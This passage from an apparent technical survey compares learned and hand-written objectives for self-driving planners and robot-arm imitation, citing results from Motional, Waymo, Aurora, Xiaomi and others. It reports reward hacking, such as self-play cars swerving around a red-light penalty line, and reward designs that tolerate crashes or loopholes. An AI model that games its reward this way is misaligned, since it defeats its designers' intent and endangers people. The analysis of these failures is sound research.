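Uber's self-driving unit went further and learned costs without hand-designed features. Its neural motion planner, first presented in 2019, used laser scans and a detailed map. As Zeng, Luo and colleagues describe in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021), the network divides the surroundings into 20-centimeter squares and gives each square a cost for every half second of the next three seconds. A square in an intersection can therefore be cheap now and expensive two seconds later, when a crossing car will be there. The planner samples many paths that the car could physically drive and picks the cheapest:

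s* = arg minₛ Σₜ cₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the car's position at time t and cₜ is the grid of costs for that time.

Nobody can label the correct cost of a square, so Zeng and colleagues trained the network with a margin, much as Ratliff and colleagues had done for off-road robots. At each time step, a sampled path must cost more than the driver's by at least d + γ. Here d is the distance in meters between the two paths, and γ is a fixed penalty that applies only if the sampled path breaks a rule at that moment, for example by hitting a vehicle or moving before a red light has changed. The penalty built a stated objective into the training of the learned cost. A path two meters from the driver's must cost at least 2 more, or at least 2 + γ more if it also hits a car.

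The test used 1,000 recorded scenarios from several North American cities and measured how often a planned path would overlap with another vehicle within three seconds:

| Method | Planned paths with a collision within 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Hand-written cost | 2.21% |
| Behavior cloning | 1.72% |
| Learned cost without the rule penalty | 1.40% |
| Learned cost with the rule penalty | 0.78% |

About two thirds of the improvement over cloning came from the penalty engineers had written. The clone's paths were closer to the driver's, 1.92 meters away after three seconds compared with 2.35, but led to more than twice as many collisions. The hand-written cost was a weak baseline, with only three values: one for drivable road, one for detected objects and one for everything else. All of these results are open loop.

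Two later systems built on similar ideas. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) trained its costs to imitate human driving while avoiding collisions and traffic violations, and could in principle learn a wider safety margin for oncoming cars than for parked ones. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) instead turned the costs of about 1,000 template paths into probabilities and trained the network to give the expert's path a high probability.

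### DriveIRL

Motional, a self-driving company that tests its cars in Las Vegas, used probabilities of this kind to drive on public roads. Its planner, DriveIRL, which Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues introduced in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), repeats the following steps as it drives:

1. A hand-written generator proposes paths, usually 50 to 150 of them. They all lead back to the planned route and differ mainly in speed, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to moderate acceleration at 1.5 m/s².
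2. An optional safety filter discards dangerous paths. It assumes that the car follows a path for one second and then brakes firmly, while all other vehicles brake hard. If the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 meters, the filter rejects the path.
3. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters gives each remaining path a reward, and the car starts to follow the path with the highest reward.

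The network assigns each candidate path a reward based on features such as the time until a predicted collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead, how abruptly the acceleration changes, and the speed limit. It learned how to weigh these features from about 556 hours of expert driving in the center of Las Vegas. Training used the maximum entropy rule that Ziebart and colleagues had applied to taxi routes, and treated the candidates as the only possible paths. If three candidates have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training raises the probability of the candidate that represents the driver's choice, and focuses on scenes where that probability is still low. A scene keeps 81% of its usual weight when the probability is 10%, but only 1% when it is 90%.

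An image classifier uses the same rule to choose between labels such as "cat" and "dog". In DriveIRL the labels are paths, and the correct answer is whatever the human did. This could fairly be called a form of copying from a fixed set of options. It differs from a cloned policy mainly in that the network receives the predicted consequences of each option, including options that no driver took. Removing one of these predictions, the time-to-collision feature, raised the collision rate in 1,000 simulated scenarios from 0.1% to 5.5%.

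DriveIRL's reward only has to rank the paths its generator proposes, though, so success on the road doesn't show that the reward describes what drivers want in general. A planner that searched freely for the highest reward might find a strange path that the network overrates. DriveIRL can't choose such a path unless the generator proposes it.

The driver's exact path is almost never among the candidates, so the software substitutes the candidate closest to it, after removing any that might be unsafe. When Phan-Minh and colleagues skipped the removal, the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. A candidate can be close to a careful driver's path and still stop a little too late. Engineers' judgments about safety therefore influenced this inferred objective even when the safety filter was off.

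In the first road tests, on the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles without the filter, and the safety driver took over twice because of unwanted behavior. With the filter, it drove 6.9 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it. These distances are too short to show much about safety.

### TreeIRL and the road tests in Las Vegas

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *TreeIRL* that most of DriveIRL's candidate trajectories involve too much braking or acceleration for the situation. Sometimes none of them is suitable, and then even a perfect scorer can't pick a good one.

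Their new planner, also built at Motional, finds candidates with Monte Carlo tree search, a method the Go program AlphaGo also used. The car can change its acceleration in one of five ways every half second of an imagined drive, which gives about 150 billion possible sequences over eight seconds. The search tries 400 times to extend the most promising sequences, using predictions of what the car ahead will do, and passes 100 candidates to the learned scorer.

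An explicit reward guides the search, with terms for comfort, speed, collisions, following distance and where to stop. Before scaling, the penalty for braking is 0.2 times the square of the deceleration, and the penalty for a collision is 10 times the square of the difference in speed. Braking at 5 m/s² gives a penalty of 5 per step, while hitting a stationary car at 10 m/s gives a penalty of 1,000. The search can find that braking is better without any recordings of crashes or near misses.

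The researchers compared several planners in simulation and drove four of them on public roads in Las Vegas:

| Planner | Miles on the road | Miles per safety takeover | Collision rate in 134 hard cut-ins | Collision rate in 7,051 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Not driven | – | – | 5% |
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.43 | 0.34 | 1% |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 1% |
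| Tree search with stated reward | 115.8 | 7.68 | 0.31 | 1% |
| TreeIRL (tree search plus IRL scorer) | 268.4 | 17.89 | 0.19 | 1% |

The last two columns come from simulations in which the other cars replay recorded movements. In a hard cut-in, another car suddenly appears a short distance ahead.

The right-hand column is the most direct comparison of copying and inferring in this period, and it favors inferring. DriveIRL used the imitation model's network to interpret the scene. But it also had a generator that kept the car near its lane and training labels that excluded likely collisions, so its advantage can't be credited entirely to the learned reward. The imitation model was built to forecast traffic and had no closed-loop training, and Motional never drove it on the road.

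The road results are based on few takeovers. Dividing the miles driven by the average miles per takeover gives about 45 takeovers for DriveIRL, 13 for DriveIRL with the filter, and 15 each for tree search and TreeIRL. If takeovers occur independently, 15 in 268.4 miles would be compatible with a true average between about 11 and 32 miles per takeover. DriveIRL without the filter was clearly worse than the rest, but the results for DriveIRL with the filter and tree search alone are too close to show which is better.

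Counting all safety takeovers, TreeIRL improved on DriveIRL about 12-fold. Tomov and colleagues put the improvement at close to two orders of magnitude, which holds for failures to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. DriveIRL had about 25 of these and TreeIRL had none.

A takeover also depends on the safety driver's judgment. When the team replayed the events in simulation, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. Motional was testing its own planners with its own staff, and the two DriveIRL versions used different software from the other two to turn a planned path into motion. All four planners controlled only the car's speed along the middle of its lane, so the tests did not cover lane changes or steering around an obstacle.

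### What the learned reward lacked, and what it added

The usual explanation for DriveIRL's weakness is that its training data included few dangerous situations. Expert drivers keep their distance, and only about 6% of the recorded scenes showed the car following another closely. The recordings contain many comparisons between following a car and hitting it when the car starts at a comfortable distance, but few that show how hard to brake when the gap is almost gone. Phan-Minh and colleagues repeated rare scenes in the training data, but this did not improve their main model.

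Rarity can't be the whole explanation, however, because more than half of DriveIRL's 45 takeovers occurred while it was following another car, a routine part of driving in Las Vegas. About 12 involved cut-ins. The poor set of options probably mattered as much as the scarce data. In the cut-ins that Tomov and colleagues examined, DriveIRL braked too little without the filter and too hard with it, because the filter had removed the gentle options and left few good ones.

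TreeIRL introduced better candidates and an explicit penalty for collisions together, so the tests don't show how much each contributed. The filter results partly answer this, because the filter only removed dangerous options and left the learned scorer unchanged. With the filter, takeovers fell from one every 1.43 miles to one every 6.76, but driving became slower and rougher, with staff noting about every 3 miles that the car was going too slowly.

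The inferred objective most clearly improved comfort. Test staff reported jerky driving once every 2.8 miles for tree search with the stated reward, and once every 13.4 miles when the learned scorer was added. The benefit was smaller in the car's own measurements, where mild but uncomfortable braking became about half as frequent, while harsh braking and brief taps on the brakes hardly changed. In simulation, DriveIRL without the filter stayed closer to the human driver's path than the other planners did.

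The scorer seems to have helped with safety too. In simulations of hard cut-ins, adding it to tree search reduced the collision rate from 0.31 to 0.19. Both versions used the same stated reward, so the scorer had apparently learned something about timing from the people in the recordings that the engineers' formula left out. But the filtered version of DriveIRL had a slightly lower collision rate in those simulations, 0.16, and did much worse than TreeIRL on the road.

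### Aurora's division of labor

Aurora, a company that builds self-driving trucks, deliberately combines learned and stated objectives. Drew Bagnell, one of its founders, worked on Crusher's learned costs. In *AI Alignment* (2024), he explains that Aurora's system proposes possible behaviors and ranks them many times a second, using a reward learned from expert drivers. The core techniques are maximum entropy IRL and LEARCH, the method that trained Crusher. Aurora had also built and tested networks that drive from sensor data without meaningful intermediate steps. Bagnell's *AI Transparency* (2024) explains that Aurora decided against them because they are hard to repair. If such a network fails to move at a green light, engineers can only add data, retrain it and hope that fixes the problem. If a system makes separate predictions, engineers can check whether it misread the light or expected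 another car to run a red one.

Engineers add rules that the truck must always obey, such as staying on the roadway. Bagnell says many of these rules cover very rare events "where data-driven AI is weakest", including vehicles driving the wrong way on a highway. Expert drivers may never have faced such an event, and may handle it badly if they do. Rules also help when a common driving habit is wrong. Aurora's Chris Urmson notes in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024) that people often roll through stop signs, and a system that copies them will do the same.

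For other rare events, Aurora's staff label what the truck should do in simulated situations. These labels can include preferences between two possible behaviors, which developers also use to train language models. The labels provide information about what people want in situations no driver has recorded, although a person judging a simulated emergency may choose differently from one driving through it.

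By June 2026, Aurora's autonomous vehicles had driven 440,000 miles, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). That is far more than Motional drove in its tests, but Aurora's trucks use the rules and the learned ranking together, so we can't tell from the mileage how well either would do alone.

Motional has moved in a similar direction. Hu (2025), in *Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning*, describes a successor that still generates paths and ranks them with a learned model. Its training now includes closed-loop practice and reinforcement learning, with explicit rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules.

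## 2021–2026: adding stated rewards and practice in simulation

Before Motional added rewards and closed-loop practice to its planner, Lu and colleagues tested a similar combination at Waymo, using simulation and more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Waymo's earlier ChauffeurNet was trained with penalties for collisions but without practice in simulation. The new policy drove in a simulator during training, so it received rewards and penalties for the situations its own steering led to.

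### Imitation plus a safety reward

Training maximized the sum of two terms:

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the discounted reward from driving, the second is the cloning objective, and λ sets the weight of cloning. Both terms shape the policy in situations where recordings of human driving are plentiful. In situations unlike any recording, the cloning term gives little guidance, so the reward mostly determines the policy.

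The reward had two parts. One penalized gaps of less than a meter to other vehicles. The other was zero while the car stayed more than a meter inside the road's edge, −1 at the edge, and −2 a meter or more beyond it. Lu and colleagues relied on imitation for speed, lanes and traffic lights, so they did not have to write a reward that covered every aspect of good driving.

They cut the recordings into ten-second scenes and ranked them by a classifier's estimate of the risk. A policy failed a scene if it hit something or left the road. These results are for policies trained on the riskiest tenth of scenes, which generally gave the best performance:

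| Training | Failures in the riskiest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the riskiest scenes, the combination failed 38% less often than the next best method, adversarial imitation, which is related to GAIL. Over all scenes, adversarial imitation did slightly better, though the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. The combination also covered less distance, and a more cautious car has fewer chances to hit anything. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety.

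The reward made up for some of the missing demonstrations. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the riskiest 1% of scenes (about 40,000), the model trained by imitation alone failed in 7.66% of the riskiest test scenes, while the model trained with both imitation and the reward failed in 3.61%. Adding ordinary driving, for a full set of 6.4 million training scenes, raised the imitation-only model's failure rate in the riskiest test scenes to 9.74%, its worst result.

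The other vehicles and pedestrians in the simulator replayed their recorded movements, so they could not brake for a car that behaved differently from the original driver. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures from each method. In 15 of the combination's failures, a replayed road user ran into the car after it had departed from the recording, compared with 6 for adversarial imitation. A real driver would have avoided some of these collisions, so the test may understate the combination's advantage. Another 7 of the combination's failures involved entering the wrong lane or merging badly, which adversarial imitation never did. But adversarial imitation clipped objects 16 times, compared with 8 for the combination. A path that grazes a parked car resembles human driving almost as closely as one that just misses it, so only a collision penalty separates the two sharply.

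### The rule-based planner that won on nuPlan

If a short stated reward helps this much, a planner might do well with stated objectives alone. Researchers could test this on nuPlan, a public benchmark built from recorded city driving. In each test, a planner drives for 15 seconds and receives a score from 0 to 100 for progress, safety, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) presented PDM-Closed, a planner that follows the middle of the lane. It simulates a few speeds and sideways offsets, scores each with hand-written rules and picks the best. This simple planner beat the learned ones in closed-loop tests. The paper also found that accuracy in open-loop tests did not predict how well a planner would drive, as Waymo had seen with ChauffeurNet.

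PDM-Closed kept its lead over imitation for years. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, lists scores on a standard set of 1,118 scenes. In tests where traffic reacts to the car, PDM-Closed scores 92.12, while planners trained mainly to imitate people score between about 64 and 83.

The benchmark suits PDM-Closed, however, because its reacting vehicles keep their distance using the same simple formula that the planner uses to choose its own speeds. On a set of 272 harder scenes with replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scores only 65.08, while several imitation planners score between 70 and 77. Rules for following a lane are enough for most of the benchmark, but they work less well in the scenes where imitation also struggles.

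### How a reward can accept too many crashes

Training a policy by RL alone requires a reward that covers everything engineers want from the car. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that had tried this and examined 10 closely. They proposed eight checks for a reward function:

| Problem to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|
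| Rewarding a way of driving instead of a result | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic pedestrian |
| Ranking two drives differently from people | A drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Accepting too much risk | Driving scores higher than staying parked even with frequent crashes |
| Loopholes that a policy can learn | A car circles to collect the reward for progress repeatedly |
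| Missing considerations | A reward for progress alone permits harsh braking |
| Counting something twice | Penalties for collisions and for repairs both include damage to the car |
| Tuning the reward until the policy looks right | All eight teams that described their process had done this |
| Incomplete description | Only one of the ten papers fully specified its task, including when a drive ends |

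Failing any of the first four checks reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the car earned reward for driving in particular ways, such as staying near the center of the lane.

For the check on risk, Knox and colleagues compare a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays where it is. One of their cases is a reward that Isele and colleagues used in 2018 for crossing an intersection. The car gets +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-meter crossing that takes four seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds:

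- A successful crossing earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway earns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Staying put until time runs out earns −1.

Let p be the probability of crossing safely. Driving and staying put are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p ≈ 0.835. The reward therefore favors setting out if the car manages slightly more than five safe crossings for every crash. That is one crash per 110 meters.

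This was one of the better rewards. Of the nine that allowed the comparison, seven scored the trip with the crash higher than staying parked, although one of the seven came from a racing game. A reward published with the CARLA simulator gave one point per meter of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, a one-kilometer trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 501, and staying parked scores 0. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, about one crash per kilometer would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American crashes about 2,000 times less often than that.

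A policy trained on a lenient reward can still drive far more safely than the reward requires, because a trip without a crash always scores higher than the same trip with one. The leniency matters when driving more safely lowers the score in other ways. At a blind intersection, for example, the intersection reward penalizes a long wait more than a small chance of a collision.

Raising the penalty enough can make training difficult. For the intersection reward to require 100,000 kilometers between crashes, the car would have to make about 5 million safe crossings per crash, and the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 9 million. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so with such a penalty it could learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that grows as the driving improves. Imitation is one way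 to get that starting policy.

Other parts of the reward are hard even to define. If progress is the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Most people would prefer the second taxi. A reward learned from people also needs checking. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward when nobody knows the correct one, and they recommend applying the same tests to it.

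### Self-play and the rules of the road

Training a policy in simulation also requires simulating other road users. Tomov and colleagues note that replayed traffic can teach a car to be too cautious about being hit from behind, because replayed cars never brake for it. Simple rule-based traffic can have the opposite effect, because it always brakes in time.

In *self-play*, the policy in training also drives the other vehicles, so the traffic improves along with it. The best-known example is Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which learned entirely from stated rewards, without recordings of human driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites Gigaflow's result of more than 3 million simulated kilometers between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. Gigaflow also scored 93.80 on nuPlan's standard scenes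 with reacting traffic, slightly above PDM-Closed.

Self-play produces many of the awkward situations that good drivers avoid. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows two versions of the same camera-based planner starting close to the edge of the road. The version trained on human driving steers too little and drifts off the road, while the one trained through self-play slows down and returns to its lane. This is one illustrated case, but Pomerleau anticipated the first version's failure in 1988.

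Sisask and colleagues built a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia, using a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometers of lanes. Each training episode placed 32 vehicles in an area 200 meters on a side. Every vehicle gained 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and lost C(1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in meters per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 meters per second, a driver with C = 1 would lose 2 points in a collision, while one with C = 0.05 would lose only 0.1, less than the 0.25 it would gain at the next waypoint. The network received these reward weights as inputs, so a single network could simulate both careful and reckless drivers. For testing, the team set the penalties to their maximum.

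On one set of CARLA routes, their network that performed better in traffic scored 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. This is weak evidence about self-play as a method, because their networks were about a tenth the size and had never trained on CARLA's maps.

The team's training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection, with a penalty for crossing it. Some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and ran the light without a penalty. This reward hacking accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed. Most of the others occurred because CARLA and the training simulator had different criteria for when a car had entered on red.

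The team had written no reward for giving way at yield lines. To see what the cars had learned, the team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one behind a yield line on a side road. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59%. Hiding the yield lines from the network changed the outcome in only one case. At crosswalks, the cars stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time.

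Cars can avoid collisions under any consistent rule about who goes first, as long as everyone follows it, so copies of one network can settle on a rule that no human driver would expect. A more capable policy could have the same problem, because the human rule is partly arbitrary. Engineers have to state that rule or let the policy learn it from people. Sisask and colleagues had difficulty stating it because they had not found a general way to determine whether a car had yielded. They suggest adding some human data.

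The modeling of pedestrians is another weakness. *SHRED* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists followed the same equations of motion as its cars. SHRED trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together but gives each type its own dynamics, goals and rewards.

### DriveZero and the human benchmark

In September 2026, Xiaomi's team reported a policy that scored higher on nuPlan than the recorded human drivers. It starts from random weights and practices in up to 196,608 simulated scenes at once, with training on 96 graphics processors taking about 21 hours. *DriveZero* gives the full reward for each step:

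rₜ = hₜ + (1 − dₜ) · (gₜ + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

Here hₜ is −1 for a collision and has a base value of −2 for leaving the road. The bonus gₜ is 0.5 when the car first reaches a goal, and dₜ is 1 if a collision or similar event ends the run. The six q values, each between 0 and 1, score lane crossing, position in the lane, distance from the curb, comfort, time to a possible collision, and speeding. Multiplying them prevents a smooth ride from making up for tailgating, because a zero on any measure makes the whole product zero. A run lasts 110 steps, or 22 seconds, so perfect driving earns 1 from the product over a full run.

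By Knox and colleagues' test, this reward is also lenient. If a stationary car gets full marks on all six measures, staying put earns 1, a successful drive earns 1.5, and a crash halfway earns −0.5. On average, driving then earns more than staying put once there are more than three successful runs per crash. The trained policy is much safer than that and scores between 97 and 99 out of 100 for avoiding collisions on nuPlan.

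Cars ahead seldom brake without warning in the recordings, so the engineers also programmed the simulator to make them do so sometimes, at up to 10 m/s², close to the limit of what tires can do.

The policy scored 0.5 to 4 points higher than the human drivers on three sets of nuPlan scenes when the surrounding traffic was replayed from recordings. The lead was 14 to 20 points when the traffic could react, but that comparison is unfair to the humans because their recorded paths can't adjust when the surrounding cars behave differently from the recording.

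NAVSIM, a related benchmark built from the same recordings, shows where such an advantage can come from. The human drivers scored 94.8 overall and the policy 95.8. The humans had perfect scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, and the policy scored slightly lower on all three. Its overall score was higher because it made more progress (91.5 points against 87.5). The report shows scenes in which the human hesitates although the road ahead is clear. Some of that hesitation was probably unnecessary, but the result means the policy is better by the benchmark's formula, which is itself a stated objective.

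Neither that formula nor the reward for the policy that produced the headline results accounts for red lights. In a separate experiment, the team added a red-light penalty. Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03% in scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light. But the policy's nuPlan scores dropped by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so choosing a policy by benchmark score alone would have meant leaving the penalty out.

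The claim that the policy learns without human demonstrations also needs some qualification. The policy never copies a driver's path, but the recordings provide its starting scenes, and its training goals are places the driver later reached. These goals may not be essential, since *TerraTransfer* (2026) describes training a self-play policy on nuPlan's maps alone, with computer-generated starting positions and goals. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a policy trained only through self-play outscored the leading dedicated planners on nuPlan's standard scenes with reactive traffic.

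Xiaomi's policy receives the exact positions of nearby road users, so the team used it to train a second network that receives only camera images. In a small-scale comparison, training on the policy's paths gave a slightly lower NAVSIM score than training on human paths, 93.61 against 93.92. The score rose to 94.41 when the team added the policy's paths to other destinations from the same scene. Engineers can generate as many of these extra paths as they want from a trained policy, whereas a recording contains only the path one driver took to one destination. DAgger likewise needed an expert who could provide new answers on request.

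The camera-based version, which had not been trained for HUGSIM, also drove in that closed-loop simulator, which is reconstructed from real scenes. Better training clearly improved driving in the easy scenes, where Xiaomi's system scored 81.9 and a comparable system that learned from human paths scored 64.8. Both did badly in the most extreme scenes, scoring 27.6 and 25.8 respectively.

Xiaomi has also driven a small fleet with the policy that receives positions instead of images. For those cars, the team used self-play so that the simulated traffic would respond more naturally. Self-play had made almost no difference on nuPlan, where the reacting vehicles follow a formula. The report describes a demonstration on a crowded city road but gives no distances or takeover rates.

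### Adding human driving back

*SPACeR* (2025) identifies differences from human behavior as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, so it uses a large model of human driving to supply part of the reward.

A little human data may be enough. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained driving policies on different numbers of maps, with and without human demonstrations. With 100 maps and no demonstrations, their policy caused a collision in 28.9% of tests against rule-based traffic. Adding thirty minutes of human driving reduced this to 16.8%, but adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Using more maps had a larger effect. A policy trained on 1,000 maps without demonstrations caused a collision in 5.8% of tests.

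Combining imitation and reward can also cause problems, because the two may push the same network in opposite directions. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoIRL-AD*, train two policies side by side, one by imitation and one mainly by RL. Periodically, the software compares the rewards they earn. If the gap is moderate, it moves the weaker policy's parameters toward the stronger one's, and if the gap is large, it replaces them with the stronger one's. The reward for each step is zero if the planned path hits something, and otherwise rises as the action gets closer to the human driver's. RL helped most in rare scenes and in a city absent from the training data, and less where demonstrations were plentiful. Waymo's results had the same pattern. But Zheng and colleagues measured planned paths against recordings, so their results don't show how the car would drive in closed loop.

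Another way to prepare for rare situations is to search for them during training. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) adds an adversary that controls other vehicles and looks for plausible behavior that the driving policy handles badly. Ideally, it would choose a movement y for another vehicle with probability

P(y) ∝ P₀(y) · exp(−J(y)/τ)

P₀ is the probability of that movement in ordinary traffic, J is the reward the driving policy would earn in response, and τ controls how strongly the adversary favors difficult cases. Suppose the car in the next lane stays there 95% of the time and cuts in sharply 5% of the time, and the policy earns 5 when the car stays and 1 when it cuts in. With τ = 1, the adversary would choose the cut-in about 74% of the time. Once the policy has learned to earn 4 when the car cuts in, the adversary would choose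 the cut-in only about 13% of the time, and training can concentrate on other weaknesses.

The paper reports that policies trained this way cope better with unfamiliar dangerous situations. The factor P₀ keeps the adversary from generating absurd traffic, but it also excludes any event that the traffic model gives zero probability, such as a mattress falling off a truck, however badly the policy would respond to it.

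## 2016–2026: robot arms and humanoids trained from demonstrations

While self-driving teams were adding stated rewards and simulated practice to imitation, most teams that taught robot arms to handle objects still relied on imitation alone. One reason is that contact is hard to predict. To plan how to open a small plastic cup, a robot would need a model of how the cup tips when a finger nudges it and how the lid bends when the finger pries it up. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argue that building such a model would take significant research for each task. A policy can be much simpler than the model because it can react to where the cup and lid actually are.

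Cost functions are also hard to write for these tasks. Folding a T-shirt can take nine steps, and a cost function would have to score every crumpled shape along the way. Hand-written cost functions can fail even with rigid objects. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) wrote one for putting a plate in a dish rack, and the robot learned to move so aggressively that it cracked one of the plates.

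Demonstrations are fairly easy to collect by remote control. Zhao and colleagues built ALOHA, a system in which a person moves two small robot arms by hand and two larger ones follow. It cost less than $20,000 and recorded joint positions and images from four cameras 50 times a second. The controls have to suit the task, though. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked an expert to use a hand-cranked egg beater through a pair of robot arms. The expert failed all ten attempts without force feedback and succeeded in all ten with it.

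### Committing to several actions at once

In this kind of work, an error of a few millimeters can ruin a task, so small copying errors matter even more than they do in driving. One usual remedy, DAgger, would require the expert to supply corrections through the remote controls, which is slow and unnatural. Another is to disturb the arm deliberately during a demonstration, as researchers had done with a car's steering, but this can make the demonstration fail.

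Zhao and colleagues used action chunking instead. Their network uses one set of images to predict where every joint should be at each of the next k steps, and the robot carries out the whole sequence. A demonstration lasts 8 to 14 seconds, or 400 to 700 steps. With k = 100, the network makes only four to seven predictions in that time, which leaves fewer chances for one error to lead to the next.

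In simulation, average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 or 400, when the robot made few new observations as it moved. Chunks also help when a demonstrator pauses. A policy that chooses one action at a time can learn from the pause to stay still forever, like the cars that stopped at a red light and never restarted. A chunk that spans the pause includes the movement after it.

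The final version predicts a new chunk at every step and averages the overlapping predictions for the current moment, which makes the motion smoother. Zhao and colleagues trained it separately on six real tasks, mostly with 50 demonstrations each, or about ten minutes of data. It inserted a battery into a remote control in 96% of 25 trials, put a shoe on a dummy's foot in 92%, and opened a ziploc bag in 88%. Four earlier imitation methods never completed the bag or battery task.

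The robot picked up a velcro cable tie in 92% of trials, but success roughly halved at each of the next two stages, and it threaded the tie in only 20%. The black tie was hard to see against the black table, and a small error in the first grasp could leave the tip more than a centimeter off at the end. Chunking reduces how often errors can compound, but it doesn't make the tie easier to see.

### Several right ways to act

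People also do the same task differently each time, which can make their demonstrations harder to learn from. In one of Zhao and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 86% of the time after learning from a program's demonstrations, but only 50% after learning from a person's. Chi and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to push a T-shaped block into a matching outline and can go around the block on the left or the right. A network that minimizes squared error may average the two paths and run into the block, just as a car might steer toward the divider where a road forks.

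A diffusion policy starts with a random sequence of actions and refines it in repeated steps:

xₖ₋₁ = α · (xₖ − γ · ε(O, xₖ, k) + a little new noise)

Here xₖ is the sequence with k steps of refinement left, O is the robot's current observation, and ε is the network's estimate of the noise still in the sequence. α and γ control the size of each step. For training, software adds noise to demonstrated sequences and the network learns to predict that noise. The random elements determine whether the sequence goes left or right, and because the network refines the whole sequence together, the robot doesn't switch sides halfway. The robot carries out the first part of the sequence, typically eight actions, and then the network predicts a new one.

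Trained on 136 demonstrations, this policy succeeded in 95% of 20 trials on a real robot, while two other imitation methods succeeded in 20% and 0%. When someone moved the block after the robot had finished and was leaving, the robot went back and pushed it into place, although no demonstration contained such a disturbance. In a different task, it picked up a mug it had dropped.

Chi and colleagues suggest that the policy may be able to synthesize new behavior. A simpler explanation is that a block out of place looks much like the start of an ordinary demonstration, so the training data contains plenty of examples of what to do next, even if none of them includes that particular interruption.

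Predicting several actions ahead does require some knowledge of their consequences, however. Suppose a robot's hand is 8 centimeters from its target and the demonstrator always covers half the remaining distance, so the next three moves are 4, 2 and 1 centimeters. To output all three now, a network must have learned, in effect, that the first move will leave 4 centimeters to go. Chi and colleagues derive this result for simple linear systems. So a policy that copies sequences learns a little about how the world responds, but only to the demonstrator's way of acting.

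The robot did less well on longer tasks with two arms. It unrolled a mat in 75% of 20 trials and folded a shirt in 75%. After missing its first grasp of the mat, it often got stuck repeating the same movement. It sometimes couldn't stop adjusting the shirt. A cloned policy has no measure of whether a grasp has worked or a shirt is folded well enough.

### Learning what the demonstrator wanted

An inferred reward could provide such a measure. Finn and colleagues used the maximum entropy formula from the taxi study, in which a path's probability is exp(−cost)/Z. A computer can't add up Z over every possible movement of an arm, especially if nobody has modeled how the arm and its surroundings respond. They estimated it from M paths that the robot had tried:

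Z ≈ (1/M) · Σ exp(−cost(path)) / q(path)

Dividing by q, the probability density with which the robot's policies produce that path, keeps frequently tried movements from counting too much. The robot tries some movements, the software updates the cost and improves the policy under it, and the cycle repeats. The attempts therefore concentrate on movements with low cost under the current estimate, where errors in the cost matter most.

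The team demonstrated each task 25 to 30 times by guiding the robot's arm by hand. The robot then placed a plate in the rack in every trial, while an earlier IRL method always failed. The robot also poured almonds into a cup at new positions with 84.7% success. But when the team trained a new policy with the learned cost function for pouring, success fell to 34%.

That result is some evidence against the idea that goals transfer better than actions. The cost function learned for placing the plate did work for new slots in the rack, but the one learned for pouring described the task well only near the movements used to learn it. Finn and colleagues observe that one can keep the policy and discard the cost function.

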